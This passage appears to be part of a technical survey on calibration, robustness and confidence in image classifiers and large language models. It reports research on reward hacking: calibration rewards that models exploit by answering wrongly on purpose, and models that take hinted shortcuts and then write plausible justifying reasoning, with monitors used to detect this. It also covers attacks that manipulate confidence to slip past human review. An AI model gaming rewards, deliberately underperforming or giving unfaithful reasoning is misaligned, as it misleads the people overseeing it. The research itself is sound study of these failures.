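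Smoothing the original CIFAR-10 labels had no clear effect on accuracy under attack. Without the extra images, this accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary labels and between 50.3% and 51.3% with smoothing. Gowal and colleagues used the network saved at its best point in training, so smoothing had less robust overfitting to correct.

Fixed smoothing also does not adjust for how difficult each attacked image is. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoLabel, which sets a separate target for each size of attack. AutoLabel lowers the target when the network is over-confident on validation images attacked to the same degree, but never below the network's accuracy on those images. If the network gets 60% of them right, the target stays at 0.60 or higher, whereas CCAT would lower it to 0.10 at the limit. The paper reports that AutoLabel narrows the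 gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### When higher confidence means more robustness

For one kind of classifier, higher confidence guarantees more robustness. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the correct label, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

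$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is the Euclidean length of the change. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, a share of 0.60 guarantees a radius of 0.13, and a share of 0.99 guarantees 1.16.

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, therefore train for more robustness on images where $p$ is already high and for less where it is low. This improved guaranteed robustness over earlier methods. But $p$ is a share of noisy copies, not a softmax probability, so temperature scaling doesn't change the guarantee.

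### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker may need to change only a model's confidence, not its answer. Many systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is high enough and send the rest to a person. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer can get it past this check, and lowering the confidence of right answers can overwhelm the reviewers.

Suppose a network gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.80 and 80 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. An attacker then lowers its confidence to 0.55 on the right answers and raises it to 0.99 on the wrong ones. Accuracy is still 80%, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the attack, but the expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.56.

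In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) design an attack that exposes under-confidence, whereas most work on adversarial examples concerns over-confidence. They add the resulting images to adversarial training, aiming to improve both robustness and calibration.

Good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't prevent such attacks. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested language models that state their confidence in words. One way of asking for that confidence made the models much less over-confident and better calibrated, but under attack it led to more errors and larger changes in confidence than less well-calibrated methods did.

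## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Large language models are over-confident too, and those that take a shortcut often become confident in their answer early in their reasoning. Rewards that penalise confident mistakes greatly improve calibration but reduce accuracy, by anywhere from almost nothing to several percentage points. None of these studies measured how much a large language model relied on a known shortcut before and after training with a confidence penalty. In one experiment on learning from a weaker model's labels, *raising* confidence helped.

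### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no single probability for "the class it predicts". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three substitutes:

- Token probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Twenty tokens at 0.98 each give 0.67, so long responses score low even when the model hardly hesitates.
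- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If six of eight attempts agree, the confidence is 0.75.

Later training seems to cause much of the over-confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before they are trained to follow instructions and please human raters, and that this training makes their calibration worse. The reward models that stand in for human raters often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

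### Confidence on tests with shortcuts

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on sentence pairs from MultiNLI and HANS. They also added new shortcuts, such as ending the second sentence with "and green is not red", which adds a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Adding this phrase lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.3% to 58.3% when the model reasoned step by step.

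The models' stated confidence was rarely below 60%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on the sets with shortcuts. A drop in accuracy can widen this gap even if the shortcuts don't make the models more confident. For example, if stated confidence stays at 90%, the gap grows from 9 points to 32 when accuracy falls from 81% to 58%.

These models are now old, and their reliance on shortcuts varied greatly with the prompt. Given three solved examples, the largest LLaMA 2 model recognised only 3.6% of the non-entailed pairs in the word-overlap set. When prompted to reason step by step without examples, it recognised 69.7%.

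Two later experiments changed the model or its output directly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its calibration got worse, but the change was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) stopped models from writing certain phrases associated with high confidence. One measure of calibration error fell from 0.415 to 0.334 for Nemotron, and the model maintained its accuracy. The phrases therefore affected the models' confidence but apparently not their answers.

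### Early confidence as a warning sign

A model can also take a shortcut to its answer and then write a plausible chain of reasoning to justify it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, produced this behaviour in three ways, using maths and programming problems:

- Open hint: the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one.
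- Hidden hint: during training and testing, the maths question's number is the answer. For programming, the solution stands at the start of the prompt without explanation.
- Biased reward: training also rewards any maths answer divisible by 5, or any programming answer that contains a "2".

With the hints, they counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model answered correctly with the hint and wrongly without it. With the biased reward, they counted an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passed the biased check but failed the proper one.

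They then cut each chain of reasoning after every step and estimated how committed the model already was to an answer. Confidence tended to be high from the start in shortcut reasoning and to rise gradually in faithful reasoning. They scored each response by the area under its confidence curve.

The paper's own confidence estimate is the entropy of the next token when the model has to answer immediately after each cut. This entropy is low once the model has settled on an answer. The table compares this estimate with four others for Qwen2.5-3B. Each figure is the area under the ROC curve for telling shortcut reasoning from faithful reasoning, so 0.5 is chance.

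| Estimate of confidence | Maths: open hint | Maths: hidden hint | Maths: biased reward | Code: open hint | Code: hidden hint | Code: biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the true answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Agreement between eight samples | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Model's probability that it will pass | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
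| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The likelihood of the true answer does not work as a measure of confidence under the biased reward, because the model commits to a wrong answer. The model's stated confidence is unreliable in every setting. In most settings it was lower when the model took a shortcut, so a penalty on stated confidence could miss the shortcuts it is meant to catch.

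The entropy method works in all six settings but is weak for programming with an open hint. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with code to its longer answers. Using a monitor to read the reasoning works less well. On maths, GPT-4o as the monitor had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the entropy method.

Early confidence may also be justified, since a capable model can find the answer to an easy question at once. The maths tests used only challenging questions, so they don't show how many false alarms easy questions would cause. Zhang and colleagues used the score to add a warning to suspicious responses, which made reward models favour faithful reasoning more often. They didn't train a model to be less confident early on.

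### Why rewarding only correct answers raises confidence

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a simple check: a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues explain why this leads to over-confidence:

1. The average reward on a question $x$ is the total probability of all correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y\,\text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

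2. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one always raises $J$. A model that is right 70% of the time gains by becoming right 99% of the time, and nothing rewards it for keeping alternatives open.
3. A model that puts all its probability on one correct response therefore gets the highest possible reward.
4. Similar questions produce similar probabilities, so the model is also nearly certain on new questions that resemble the training ones. Its answer there can easily be wrong.

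Their argument shows that the reward does not discourage certainty. Their claim that *every* best solution puts all its probability on one response is too strong, because splitting the probability between two correct responses also earns a reward of 1.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method that compares several responses to the same question. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, their measure of over-confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The ordinary ECE, however, *fell* from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. (By the paper's formula, over-confidence can't exceed the ECE, so they probably averaged it over the over-confident bins alone.)

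Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found something similar with stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on this task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six others, where accuracy barely changed. The trained model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. It would have got the same results by always stating 100% confidence.

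### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracts a penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best $q$ on average is the true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 60%:

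| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

The correctness reward alone would average 0.60 in both rows. With the penalty, over-confidence lowers the average reward by a third. If the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2$, so it also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

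| Training and test data | Correctness only: accuracy / ECE | With the Brier term: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| Maths, same task | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |
| Maths, five other tasks | 52.5% / 0.49 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly in every row, while accuracy changed by at most about two points. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34. But a separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, reached an ECE of 0.07 and, like temperature scaling, did not change any answers.

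### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result from the same reward. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME24 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was 26.7% against 32.0%. Over the five maths benchmarks, accuracy was only 0.9 points lower.

They attribute the problem to conflicting gradients. Confident responses are more often correct, so a training step that makes correct responses more likely usually raises confidence as well. An over-confident model needs lower confidence to become calibrated, so the two goals pull the weights in opposite directions. The calculation omits the helpful effect of higher accuracy, which itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The explanation is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible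 model and doesn't cover how easily training finds it.

Their method, DCPO, rewards correctness and calibration separately. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The confidence target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the share of correct responses in its group. If six of eight responses are correct and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

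| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average maths accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

GRPO reached 60.4% when the model didn't have to state its confidence, so DCPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

A calibration reward based on the Brier score alone can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose, because an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns the maximum reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards allow this. A safe reward must be highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right, and that average must never fall as the chance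 rises.

Adding a correctness reward doesn't always remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, a model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average if it states its confidence accurately. Doubling the Brier term lowers this to −0.08, which is less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on a modified HotpotQA and on DeepMath, a set of maths problems.

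| Reward | If right | If wrong | Exploitable? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | No | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | No | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness + double Brier | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | Below a 50% chance | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
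| Correctness + log loss | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | Below a 65% chance | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | $q$ | $q+\ln(1-q)$ | No | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

The exploitable rewards did the most relative damage on hard HotpotQA questions, as the theory predicts, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the theory only describes incentives. The double Brier reward did little harm on an easier set of maths problems, while the hybrid reward lost 20 points on DeepMath even though models can't exploit it.

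### A shortcut can earn the full reward

A calibration reward doesn't distinguish a solved problem from a copied hint. If a hidden hint is right in every training example, a model that copies it with 100% confidence gets the maximum reward of 1. If the hint is right 90% of the time and the model can solve 60% of the problems itself, the Brier term widens the hint's advantage. Copying the hint then gets an average reward of 0.81 and solving the problems gets 0.36, a gap of 0.45, compared with 0.30 under the correctness reward alone.

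DCPO is even less likely to change the model's reasoning, because its calibration reward never applies directly to the reasoning tokens. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which analyses another method, reports that calibration training turned most confident errors into low-confidence ones but left the reasoning strategy largely the same. The training mainly improved how late layers translate an existing signal into stated confidence.

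*Unsure but Certain* (2026) applies a more targeted penalty to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel. The penalty is the model's top probability for a token, multiplied by a probe's score for corrupted input and by one minus the probability of the correct token. With a probe score of 0.9, a top probability of 0.85 on a wrong token and 0.10 on the correct one, the penalty is 0.69. If the model instead gives the correct token 0.90, the penalty falls to 0.08. This resembles the softened labels for suspicious examples in smaller language models, but it targets corrupted input, which need not contain a shortcut.

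The experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the Brier term and one without, on problems with hidden hints, then compare their accuracy with the hints removed.

### When higher confidence helps

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller ones. They hoped that the large model (the student) would learn the task without copying the mistakes of the small one (the teacher). They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same large model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

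Their confidence loss mixes the teacher's label with the student's own answer:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f,\; (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\hat{f}\bigr)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's probability for one of two classes, and $\hat f$ is $f$ rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training. If the teacher gives a class 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the mixed target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

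Across 22 language tasks, this loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. The student also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Simply rewarding low entropy generally worked less well than the loss. Like entropy minimisation in self-training, the method relies on the model's own answers already being good.

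*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain with the much smaller GPT-2 models, using an $\alpha$ of 0.2. Neither experiment tested a known shortcut.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested confidence-based selection, but with image models. After a student model was trained on a teacher model's labels, it was retrained on the pictures it was most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms. Retraining on all the pictures instead of the confident ones lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 8.6 points. But when the teacher had learned from biased data and the student's pictures were balanced, the confident subset contained fewer pictures that contradicted the shortcut. Some of the gain in that setting may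 therefore come from making the student's data more like the teacher's.
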